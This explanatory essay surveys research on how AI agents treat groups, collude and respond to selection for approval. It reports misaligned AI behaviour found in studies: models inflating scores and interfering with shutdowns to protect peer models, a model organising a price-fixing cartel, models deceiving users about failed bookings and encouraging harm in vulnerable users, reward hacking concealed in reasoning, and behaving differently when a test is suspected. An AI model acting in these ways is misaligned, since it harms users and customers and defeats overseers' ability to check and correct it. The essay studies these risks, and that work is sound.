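People often favour their own group even when an experimenter has just assigned them to it at random. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in AI agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents that ran on GPT-4o mini and played pupils at a school. They split the agents into two groups and had them divide points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 1 gave the first pupil 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave each pupil 12, and later columns favoured the second pupil.

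When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents chose columns averaging close to 7. When the first recipient was from the agent's own group and the second was not, the average fell to 4.2, or about 15 points for the insider and 9 for the outsider. In another table, the average still fell to 4.7 even though favouring an insider reduced the total points awarded.

The bias vanished when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with people. The bias could return when agents doubted that the humans were real. The researchers created that doubt deliberately, so the experiment shows that this protection can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The possibility is still a practical concern, because an agent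 working online often can't tell who is human. Wang and colleagues recommend storing verified identities where an agent can't overwrite them.

The agents in this experiment gave up nothing themselves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found that group labels matter much less when agents can keep the points. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average gap between what insiders and outsiders received fell from 6.2 points out of 10 to 1.8. With GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

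Experience affected favouritism more than labels did. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested, ten rounds of play within visible groups added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones to find out what the agents had learned from it. The table shows how many more points they gave to insiders than to outsiders. Negative numbers mean outsiders got more.

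| Model | After each group favoured itself | After everyone split evenly | After the agent's group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.7 | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents did what they had seen their group do. On their own, the last three models in the table split points evenly almost every time, so they had no favouritism to copy. An agent can therefore become parochial without having an enemy, if its colleagues are already parochial. Opus 5.5 is an encouraging exception, since it copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

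A good record can also outweigh group membership, as the stronger models gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to an insider who had been stingy. This would help people who had dealt with an AI before, but not strangers. We don't know whether these models would also copy colleagues who treated people badly, because Chen didn't describe any group as human and the reports from Moltbook are disputed.

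### A preference for AI writing

AI systems can disadvantage people even when no one mentions groups. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two products, or two scientific papers, based on short descriptions. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person had written one and a model the other. They presented each pair in both orders because some models usually picked whichever came first. The table shows how often each chooser preferred the item that GPT-4 had described.

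| Chooser | Products (per cent) | Papers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53 | 52 |
| Human research assistants | 28 | 60 |

The human comparison was small and used research assistants rather than real customers. Still, people mostly preferred the human-written product descriptions, so quality probably doesn't explain the product results. For papers, people, like the models, preferred GPT-4's version, so the models may partly have been responding to better writing.

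A similar bias could keep people from being hired. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several models rewrote the opening summaries, and each model then chose between its own version and the original. After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues found that the major models' chances of choosing their own text were 67 to 82 percentage points higher than their chances of choosing the human text. With a gap of 82 points, a model choosing between two equally good summaries would pick its own about 91 per cent of the time.

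In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

This preference for AI writing could come from loyalty, familiarity or a mistaken judgement of quality. Loyalty would require a model to recognise AI writing and want its author to do well. That is hard to reconcile with Laurito and colleagues' results, since models from other companies favoured GPT-4's product descriptions as much as GPT-4 did. Some models do prefer their own writing to other AIs' writing. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28. But GPT-4o, which had one of the strongest biases against human writing, showed no consistent preference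 for its own writing over other models'.

Familiarity seems the most likely explanation. Models may find text easier to process when it resembles what they would have written, and mistake that ease for quality. Neither study told the models who had written each text, so a simple follow-up experiment could attach false author labels to the same texts. A preference that followed the label would suggest loyalty, while one that followed the wording would suggest familiarity or perceived quality.

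If the bias comes from familiarity, a rejected applicant is no better off, but the remedies differ. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. Applicants can also escape the bias by letting an AI write for them, whereas members of a hated group usually have no similar way to escape prejudice. Laurito and colleagues compare the need to use an AI to a tax on taking part in the market. People who couldn't afford the right model or preferred to write for themselves would still be at a disadvantage.

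### Cartels

Agents can also harm people by cooperating well with one another. Suppose two shops each earn 6 a week if both charge high prices and 2 if both charge low ones. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 10 for one week, after which both charge low prices. If w is the chance of another week, each shop does better to keep its price high when

6/(1 − w) > 10 + 2w/(1 − w), or w > 1/2

This is direct reciprocity, and it solves the shops' prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. High prices earn the two shops a combined 8 more a week. If customers lose 10, because some pay more and others stop buying, society is worse off by 2. An experimenter who counted only the shops' earnings would conclude that cooperation had succeeded.

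Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can find this solution without communicating. Each program learned by trial and error to set prices that raised its own profit. The programs typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly could have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually raised them again. The programs had learned to punish and forgive without any concept of a group or a customer.

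Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4 agents to seek long-term profit and never mentioned collusion, but the agents set prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices rose, and the agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war. A prudent human manager might have the same concerns, so it is hard for a regulator to distinguish collusion from ordinary caution.

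Agents that can talk also make explicit deals. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that sellers run by language models in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message one another. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which models ran competing vending-machine businesses. The company told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model persuaded its competitors to fix prices. The instruction encouraged ruthless behaviour, so this is weak evidence of what the model would do under ordinary instructions. But it shows that a model which usually behaves well towards users can organise a cartel when doing so serves its goal.

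### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides the most direct evidence that models side with one another against people's instructions. Researchers gave models ordinary tasks, such as evaluating another model, in which doing the work honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models tested sometimes acted to prevent this, for example by inflating the other model's scores or interfering with the shutdown, though nobody had asked them to. In some conditions they did so up to 99 per cent of the time. They did it more for models that had cooperated with them, but also for uncooperative ones, which reciprocity alone wouldn't explain.

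Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the researchers don't know why the models did this. The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, overextending a rule against causing harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. The researchers had not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a human employee from being fired. If they would, the behaviour would look more like misplaced mercy than solidarity among AIs. This would still be dangerous in a system people rely on to check other systems.

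Most of the models worked covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete such tasks, called the shutdown unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. People can overrule an open refusal or give the job to someone else, but they can't correct a false evaluation they don't know about.

### Which cooperation people should want

Two agents that share information to repair a hospital's software use much the same skills as two that fix prices. Whether their cooperation is acceptable depends on who bears the loss and whether those people can find out and object. Openness alone doesn't make it acceptable, since customers still lose from a cartel that everyone knows about. Cooperation can also be unacceptable when the people involved lose nothing today, if agents are hiding one another's faults from those responsible for correcting them.

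Making agents care more about each other could even make collusion more likely. In the example of the two shops, high prices bring each shop 4 more a week and cost customers 10. Let s be the weight that a shop's agent gives to customers' losses and p the weight it gives to the other shop's gain. It prefers low prices when

10s > 4 + 4p

An agent indifferent to its rival prefers low prices if s is above 0.4, but one that values its rival's profit as much as its own prefers them only if s is above 0.8. Training that raises p without raising s therefore makes cartels more attractive to agents. This is a serious problem for any programme that teaches agents to care about one another before introducing them to people.

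Training in mixed groups of humans and AIs might raise both weights, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence comes from *Social Priors* (2026), which trained models on favourable or unfavourable descriptions of people who use AI. In one test, a model could send money to a partner who might return some of it. After ten fair exchanges, models trained on the unfavourable descriptions sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a person who used an AI assistant. Models trained on the favourable descriptions sent about $8.60 to each. Training can narrow or widen the set of people a model trusts. However, with partners who had no record, both kinds of trained model sent more than the original model did, so the unfavourable descriptions didn't simply make models less trusting.

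Chen's results give some reason to expect mixed groups to help, since agents copied colleagues who were generous to the other side. But agents might learn to value only the people in their own group. Chen found that in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, an established member received about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. A convincing test would train agents alongside some people and then measure how the agents treated strangers who belonged to none of their groups and could do nothing for them.

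## Whether selection for reputation produces honesty or manipulation

Agents that treat strangers well in an experiment may care about them, or may have learned that people prefer agents that seem caring. Social selection, in which a trait spreads because of how others respond to it, could produce either. Developers apply a form of it when they train AI models to give answers that people rate highly.

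### Two predictions

Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, compares social selection to sexual selection. Choosy partners can produce extreme helpfulness, just as choosy mates can produce extreme traits such as the peacock's tail. Nobody has to aim for this result, because it follows from each person picking whoever will treat them best.

Selection for reputation may also favor manipulation. A peacock's tail attracts mates but doesn't help feed chicks. Similarly, people who choose partners by their displays of kindness may get better displays rather than kinder partners. In AI, this kind of selection could produce models that flatter users and hide their faults.

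The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) why selection might still favour real feeling over pretence. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a valuable partner, provided others can recognise the feeling. Blushes and facial expressions are hard to produce at will, so they give others some evidence of it. A pretender has to control these signs and remember who is watching, which a sincere person doesn't need to do.

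Which prediction comes true depends on how much effort pretending takes and how likely it is to fail. In the earlier example of an agent that cheats in secret, the partnership is worth 20 and refusing to help saves 1, so cheating pays whenever q, the chance of getting caught, is below 5 per cent. That leaves out k, the effort of keeping up the pretence. With k included, pretending pays only if

1 − k > 20q

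If the effort of pretending uses up half the saving, pretending is worthwhile only when q is below 2.5 per cent. Once the effort uses up the whole saving (k = 1), pretending is never worthwhile, and sincerity is the less demanding way to get chosen.

Checking takes effort too, so Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat paired with an honest person takes 6 and leaves nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to be sure of finding an honest partner, which leaves 3. If more than 75 per cent of people are honest, choosing at random earns an honest person more on average, so honest people stop checking and cheats spread. Below 75 per cent, honest people check, and cheats can pair only with one another. The same could happen with AI, since users have less reason to check models that nearly always behave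 well.

Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, identifies another problem. People sometimes help a partner in secret because they need that partner alive and well, but they have less reason to help if they can easily find another. Suppose a partner is worth 10 in future cooperation, and help would raise the partner's chance of surviving from 80 to 90 per cent. Secret help is then worth 1 to an agent that can't replace the partner, but only 0.5 to one with an even chance of finding an equally good replacement.

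Being able to choose partners weakens the incentive to help in private but strengthens the incentive to help in public. When others can see the help, and both the partner and the possible replacement would shun anyone who refused, helping is worth 9 with no replacement available and 9.5 with an even chance of one. In this example, the public incentive grows only if observers are at least 50 per cent likely to treat a refusal as a betrayal. A model trained on ratings from millions of users resembles an agent with many replacement partners, because unnoticed harm to one user barely affects its score.

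### Generosity in front of an audience

People compete to look generous. In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007), Pat Barclay and Robb Willer had pairs of people play a game in which each could donate up to $10, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then played with one of the two. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) report in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* that Barclay and Willer's players gave more when the third person could see their donations and choose between them, but not when the third person saw the donations and chance decided the pairing.

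The most generous players were also chosen more often. But Barclay and Willer found signs that some people faked generosity when doing so benefited them, and that observers grew more sceptical in those conditions. The experiment therefore gives some support to both predictions. Competitive giving seems to develop during childhood. In a similar study cited by Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues, eight-year-olds shared more when someone might choose them later, but five-year-olds did not. In Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues' own experiment, chimpanzees competed to have a third animal accept their grapes. They were more likely to raise their offers during a session than chimpanzees without a rival, but they started lower and gave no more overall.

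The human result doesn't always replicate. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that people spent about as much on helping or punishing when others could only watch as when others could also choose them as partners. The researchers suggest that the reward for being chosen was less certain than in the 2007 experiment, where a chosen player received new money to play with. In their study, the new partner could decide to send nothing.

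Partner choice can also make people more truthful. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, players cooperated more when others might select them as partners, and cooperators sent more honest gossip than defectors. This supports the prediction that selection for reputation produces honesty, although the players knew that the experiment would reward a good reputation.

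Evidence that merely feeling watched changes behaviour is weaker. In a well-known study, people put more money in a university tea room's honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. But *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* found no such effect on gifts to charity, and in *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* the effect depended on who received the money. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* tested 355 people and found that neither pictures of eyes nor a public setting made them more generous, even though those in the public setting felt more observed. It cites a meta-analysis suggesting that pictures of eyes may deter bad behaviour better than they encourage good behaviour. Audiences seem to matter most when they can do something for the people they are watching, as in the blackout scheme, where neighbours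 could see who had signed up.

### Human ratings as a selective pressure

A rater who compares two answers from a language model is making a simple form of partner choice. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more common, along with whatever traits made the rater prefer it. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) models this with replicator dynamics, a standard equation in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In this model, training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misalignment if the human rater's choices are biased.

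Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are honest and half are flattering, and a judge compares them in pairs. In 20 per cent of comparisons between an honest and a flattering answer, the judge checks the facts and picks the honest one. In the other 80 per cent, an unbiased judge picks at random, so honest answers win 60 per cent of these comparisons in total. A judge who likes flattery picks the flattering answer three times in four when not checking, so honest answers win only 40 per cent.

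After each round of training, each kind's share changes in proportion to how often it won. With the unbiased judge, the honest share rises from 50 per cent to 55 after one round and to about 89 after ten. With the biased judge, it falls to 45 and then to about 11 over the same rounds. The two judges check equally often and differ only in what they do when they haven't checked. The biased judge would have to check more than a third of the comparisons for the honest share to grow.

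So even a careless judge can select for honesty if the errors are random. Errors that all favour flattery can lead a fairly careful judge to select for it, and adding more raters with the same bias won't correct this. The example also assumes that the model gives every judge the same mixture of answers. A model that could tell which judges were likely to check its answers could be honest with them and flatter the rest.

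### Models that compete for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who compared two versions of each text. The researchers then trained each model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o judged to have each fault, before and after training with the second method.

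| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou report the increases mostly in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, but more than 95 per cent of the posts still contained none. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more accurate.

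Training made the texts more persuasive. The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their earlier selves, and when real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 56 per cent of 925 cases. It is less clear that lying caused the improvement. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its pitches won hardly any more contests. Perhaps readers like specific details, and a small model that adds more details also invents more. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

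The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so they couldn't catch a false claim, and q in the condition for pretending was effectively zero. Real customers would eventually discover what the case was made of, and some would return it or leave a bad review. The experiment is therefore most relevant to claims that people can't check, or check only after they have given their rating.

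In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices or political discussion. The model had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs if they wanted approval for doing so. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error.

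Most people don't reward a therapist for endorsing their addictions, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes suggested that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

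This finding weakens Frank's argument as applied to AI. Keeping up two kinds of behaviour takes a person constant effort, but a fairly small network learned to do it from ratings alone. The result also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that a network has plenty of room for separate rules about when to be friendly. However, the experiment made the task easier by describing the users' weaknesses in writing. A deployed chatbot would have to infer them, though people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

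Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. When the researchers let the trained models reason privately, they found some apparent scheming, but mostly elaborate justifications for whatever training had rewarded. These justifications resemble the self-deception that Trivers proposed in people.

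OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with a real product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

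Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's routine evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The flattery was so obvious that users complained publicly. A model that flattered only the people who enjoyed it, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, might have drawn far fewer complaints.

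### A penalty on openness

Developers can also select for concealment by punishing a model for what it admits. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic check. They cite this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

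According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

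If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted the suspicious words would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Both runs were small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger runs.

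People respond to similar incentives. A manager who punishes staff for reporting mistakes will hear about fewer mistakes, whether or not staff make fewer. But employees usually know they are hiding something, while training could make a model stop mentioning shortcuts without the model forming a plan to conceal them. With or without such a plan, the model's written reasoning becomes less useful to anyone checking its work.

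### Models that suspect a test

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now regularly discuss whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Cards published in 2026 report that models sometimes recognise tests and can behave differently as a result. Google's report for Gemini 4 Argon has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides what it can do.

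A model that behaves better when it suspects a test shows something like an audience effect. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1.8 per cent, while users will experience a rate of 5 per cent. A longer test will make the developer's estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to the rate users experience.

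The resemblance doesn't show that the model wants a good reputation. It may simply have learned to be more cautious with some kinds of prompt, much as a photograph was supposed to make people pay for their tea. A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, if it treats the situation as fiction in which nobody can get hurt. Whether suspicion improves or worsens its behavior, developers need to find out how the model behaves when it believes its actions are real.

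### Evidence that is harder to fake

People already discount kindness that earns credit. *Maimonides’ Ladder* (De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues) found that participants judged a gift more charitable when neither giver nor recipient knew who the other was than when the giver knew the recipient's identity. Developers could likewise give more weight to what a model does in routine work, where it has little reason to expect a reward for looking good. They could also ask users for their ratings weeks later, when a flattered user may have come to regret the advice. This would have the same effect as having the judge in the earlier example check more often.

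Frank's signals, such as blushing, work because people can't easily control them, and a language model has no equivalent. It produces every word that others read, including its written reasoning. How far others can trust that reasoning depends partly on how well the model can control it, which developers may not know. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

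Longer observation helps reveal faults that appear at random. If a model does something harmful in one in every 1,000 tasks, watching 3,000 tasks gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But watching a million tasks won't reveal a fault that appears only when the model could gain a great deal of power, unless one of them offers that opportunity. People often learn who their real friends are in a crisis, when helping requires a sacrifice. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI a real test of this kind, and a model may recognise a staged one. Each new version of a model also needs its own record.

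Researchers can also record the model's internal activity when they know it is telling the truth and when they know it isn't, then train a simple detector to distinguish the two. Such a detector doesn't rely on what the model writes. But it may fail on kinds of deception that were missing from the examples, and it would probably miss a model whose training had led it to believe its own excuses.

Using the detector's verdict as a reward would repeat Google's accident, since training could favour deception that the detector misses. Using the detector only to decide whether to release a finished model is safer, but this is still a form of selection. If a training method makes every version deceptive and the detector misses one in ten, developers who keep retraining until a version passes will release a deceptive model after about ten attempts on average.

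## Whether users reward trustworthy AI

A model that passes its developer's tests still has to win customers. Boudry and Friederich expect customers to help domesticate AI by favouring safe systems, as airline passengers favour safe airlines. In a biological market, the ability to choose partners keeps those partners honest when the choosers have alternatives, can see what they are getting, can leave easily and suffer the consequences themselves. A reef fish with several cleaner fish nearby meets all four conditions, but a person using a chatbot meets some of them only partly.

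| What the chooser needs | A fish visiting a cleaner | A person using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Other cleaners nearby | A few large companies, which train their models in similar ways |
| A view of quality | Feels a bite at once | Can judge tone and usefulness, but seldom hidden faults |
| An easy exit | Swims away | May lose saved conversations and familiar habits |
| A stake in the result | Suffers the bite itself | May pass the harm on to someone else |

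For individuals, leaving is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that analysts advise users to download old conversations before quitting, which is a nuisance but not a great barrier. A business that has built its software around one model has much more to redo. It is harder for users to see how good an AI is and to have a stake in the result, especially now that a few companies serve more than a billion people.

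### Choosing between people and bots

People can learn to reward trustworthy AI when they see the results of their choices. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a player called the selector had 10 points to keep or invest in one of two candidates. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the candidate who received it decided how many of the 30 points to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In most groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, which was given the rules but no instructions about strategy. Across the three studies, 975 people played for real money.

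In the first study's mixed groups, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people returned 11.4. The bots also kept their promises better and wrote messages more than twice as long. The table shows how often selectors chose each kind of candidate. In the remaining rounds, the selectors kept their points.

| Study | Rounds | Chose a bot (per cent) | Chose a person (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, identities hidden | All | 41 | 45 |
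| 2, identities shown | First two | 36 | 53 |
| 2, identities shown | Second half | 54 | 39 |
| 3, identities hidden, longer game | Second half | 50 | 41 |

Selectors in the first study expected about 13 points from people and 14 from bots when they couldn't tell which was which. They had attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots. Labels corrected much of this, but at first they made selectors less willing to choose bots. Selectors seem to have simply preferred dealing with people, since they didn't expect bots to return less. In the longer game, bots eventually did better than people even without labels, though by then many selectors had stopped investing.

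Competition from bots did not make the human candidates more generous. In the second study, labeled human candidates returned less in later rounds. Candidates had no names, so a person who returned more bore the whole loss but improved only the reputation of people in general. The bots all ran on one model and behaved much alike, so selectors could infer a good deal from the label "bot", which is why copies of a model can share a reputation in a way that strangers can't.

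Other experiments are less favourable to AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI. In an earlier study described by Scientific American, a bot posing as a person was better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but players who knew it was a bot never got past their distrust. However, when *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, only the Americans cooperated less with AI than with people.

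Jiang and colleagues' selectors saw exactly how many points each candidate returned after every round. Ordinary users have no such score, so they rely on impressions. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports that an AI's apparent friendliness affects how much people trust it, and *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) points out that people may strongly prefer one of two agents that perform equally well. A friendly manner is much easier to train into a model than trustworthiness.

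### When users prefer flattery

A flattering AI can be pleasant to use without being trustworthy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that each of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models replied in 51 per cent of cases that the writer was not in the wrong.

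Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, using either a flattering version or a franker one. People who got the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Fortune (2026) reports a 13 per cent increase in willingness to return.

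A small difference like this could matter a lot in a market. If 60 per cent of users return to a frank chatbot after each conversation and 68 per cent return to a flattering one, then after five conversations the frank chatbot will have kept 8 per cent of its users and the flattering one 15 per cent. But the participants reported only what they intended to do, and they had no time to find out whether the advice was good. Some might return to a frank chatbot after flattering advice got them into trouble.

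Telling people that chatbots flatter them may not be enough. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know this. According to The Decoder, giving the chatbot a neutral tone made no difference, nor did reminding participants that its answers came from an AI. Switching to another model wouldn't have helped much either, since all 11 flattered to some degree. The friend who never gets an apology isn't the chatbot's customer, so a satisfied user can keep rewarding a product that harms someone else.

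Users have also protested to keep a model they liked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they found the new model cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o's most flattering update that April. The protest shows that users can quickly change a company's decision, but they were not necessarily asking for flattery. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its personality. The protest also doesn't show what the many users who said nothing wanted.

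### Leaving over a company's conduct

The best-documented case of users switching AI providers because of a company's conduct began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for a classified US military network. Anthropic had refused to go ahead with a similar arrangement. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of how the two companies' apps fared in the United States.

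| Measure | Change from the day before |
|---|---|
| Claude downloads, 27 February | Up 37 per cent |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51 per cent |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | Down 13 per cent |
| ChatGPT downloads, 1 March | Down 5 per cent |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295 per cent |

By 2 March, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. About four times as many people removed ChatGPT on 28 February as on the previous day, but this could still be a small share of users. If one user in 10,000 normally removed it, four in 10,000 did that day. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explains that the number in its headline combines website pledges, social media shares and app data, so it isn't a count of people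 who left. These figures are good evidence that some users will punish a company and reward its rival within days, but they don't show how many stayed away.

The users were judging the companies rather than their models, since the dispute concerned a military contract and had nothing to do with how either chatbot treated its users. Someone who moved to Claude because they admired Anthropic's refusal had learned something about the company's managers, but little about whether its model would hide a mistake. Models from both companies were among the 11 that flattered users in the study by Cheng and colleagues. A company can also replace the model behind a familiar name overnight, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update, while its reputation stays the same.

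Selection among companies still matters for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A well-behaved model can do damage if a careless company gives it too much access, and a careful company might contain a bad model. But an honest company can unknowingly sell a deceptive model, and customers who trust the company will then trust the model too.

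### Users who check

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have used evolutionary game theory to work out when trustworthy development spreads. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) treat trust as checking less often. Developers in their model make either safe or unsafe AI. Some users always adopt it, some never do, and others check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Developers and users both copy whichever strategies do best.

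A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the checkers matter. Each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. A developer earns 4 in each round in which a user adopts its product, but making the product safe takes 1 of that. A safe developer therefore earns 3 a round from everyone. An unsafe one earns 4 a round from a trusting user, but a checking user leaves after the first round, which brings the average down to 0.4. If a fraction x of users are trusting and the rest check, safety is the better strategy when

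3 > 4x + 0.4(1 − x), or x < 0.72

Safe development spreads only if at least 28 per cent of users check. The rest get a safe product without making any effort.

The weakness of this arrangement is that users stop checking when few developers are unsafe. Unsafe products then spread again, just as cheats return in Frank's account of honest partners. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 a round to a user, an unsafe one does 4 worth of harm, and checking takes effort worth 0.36. Checking saves a user 3.6 a round when the developer is unsafe and nothing when it is safe, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of developers are unsafe. If checking takes twice the effort, that threshold rises to 20 per cent.

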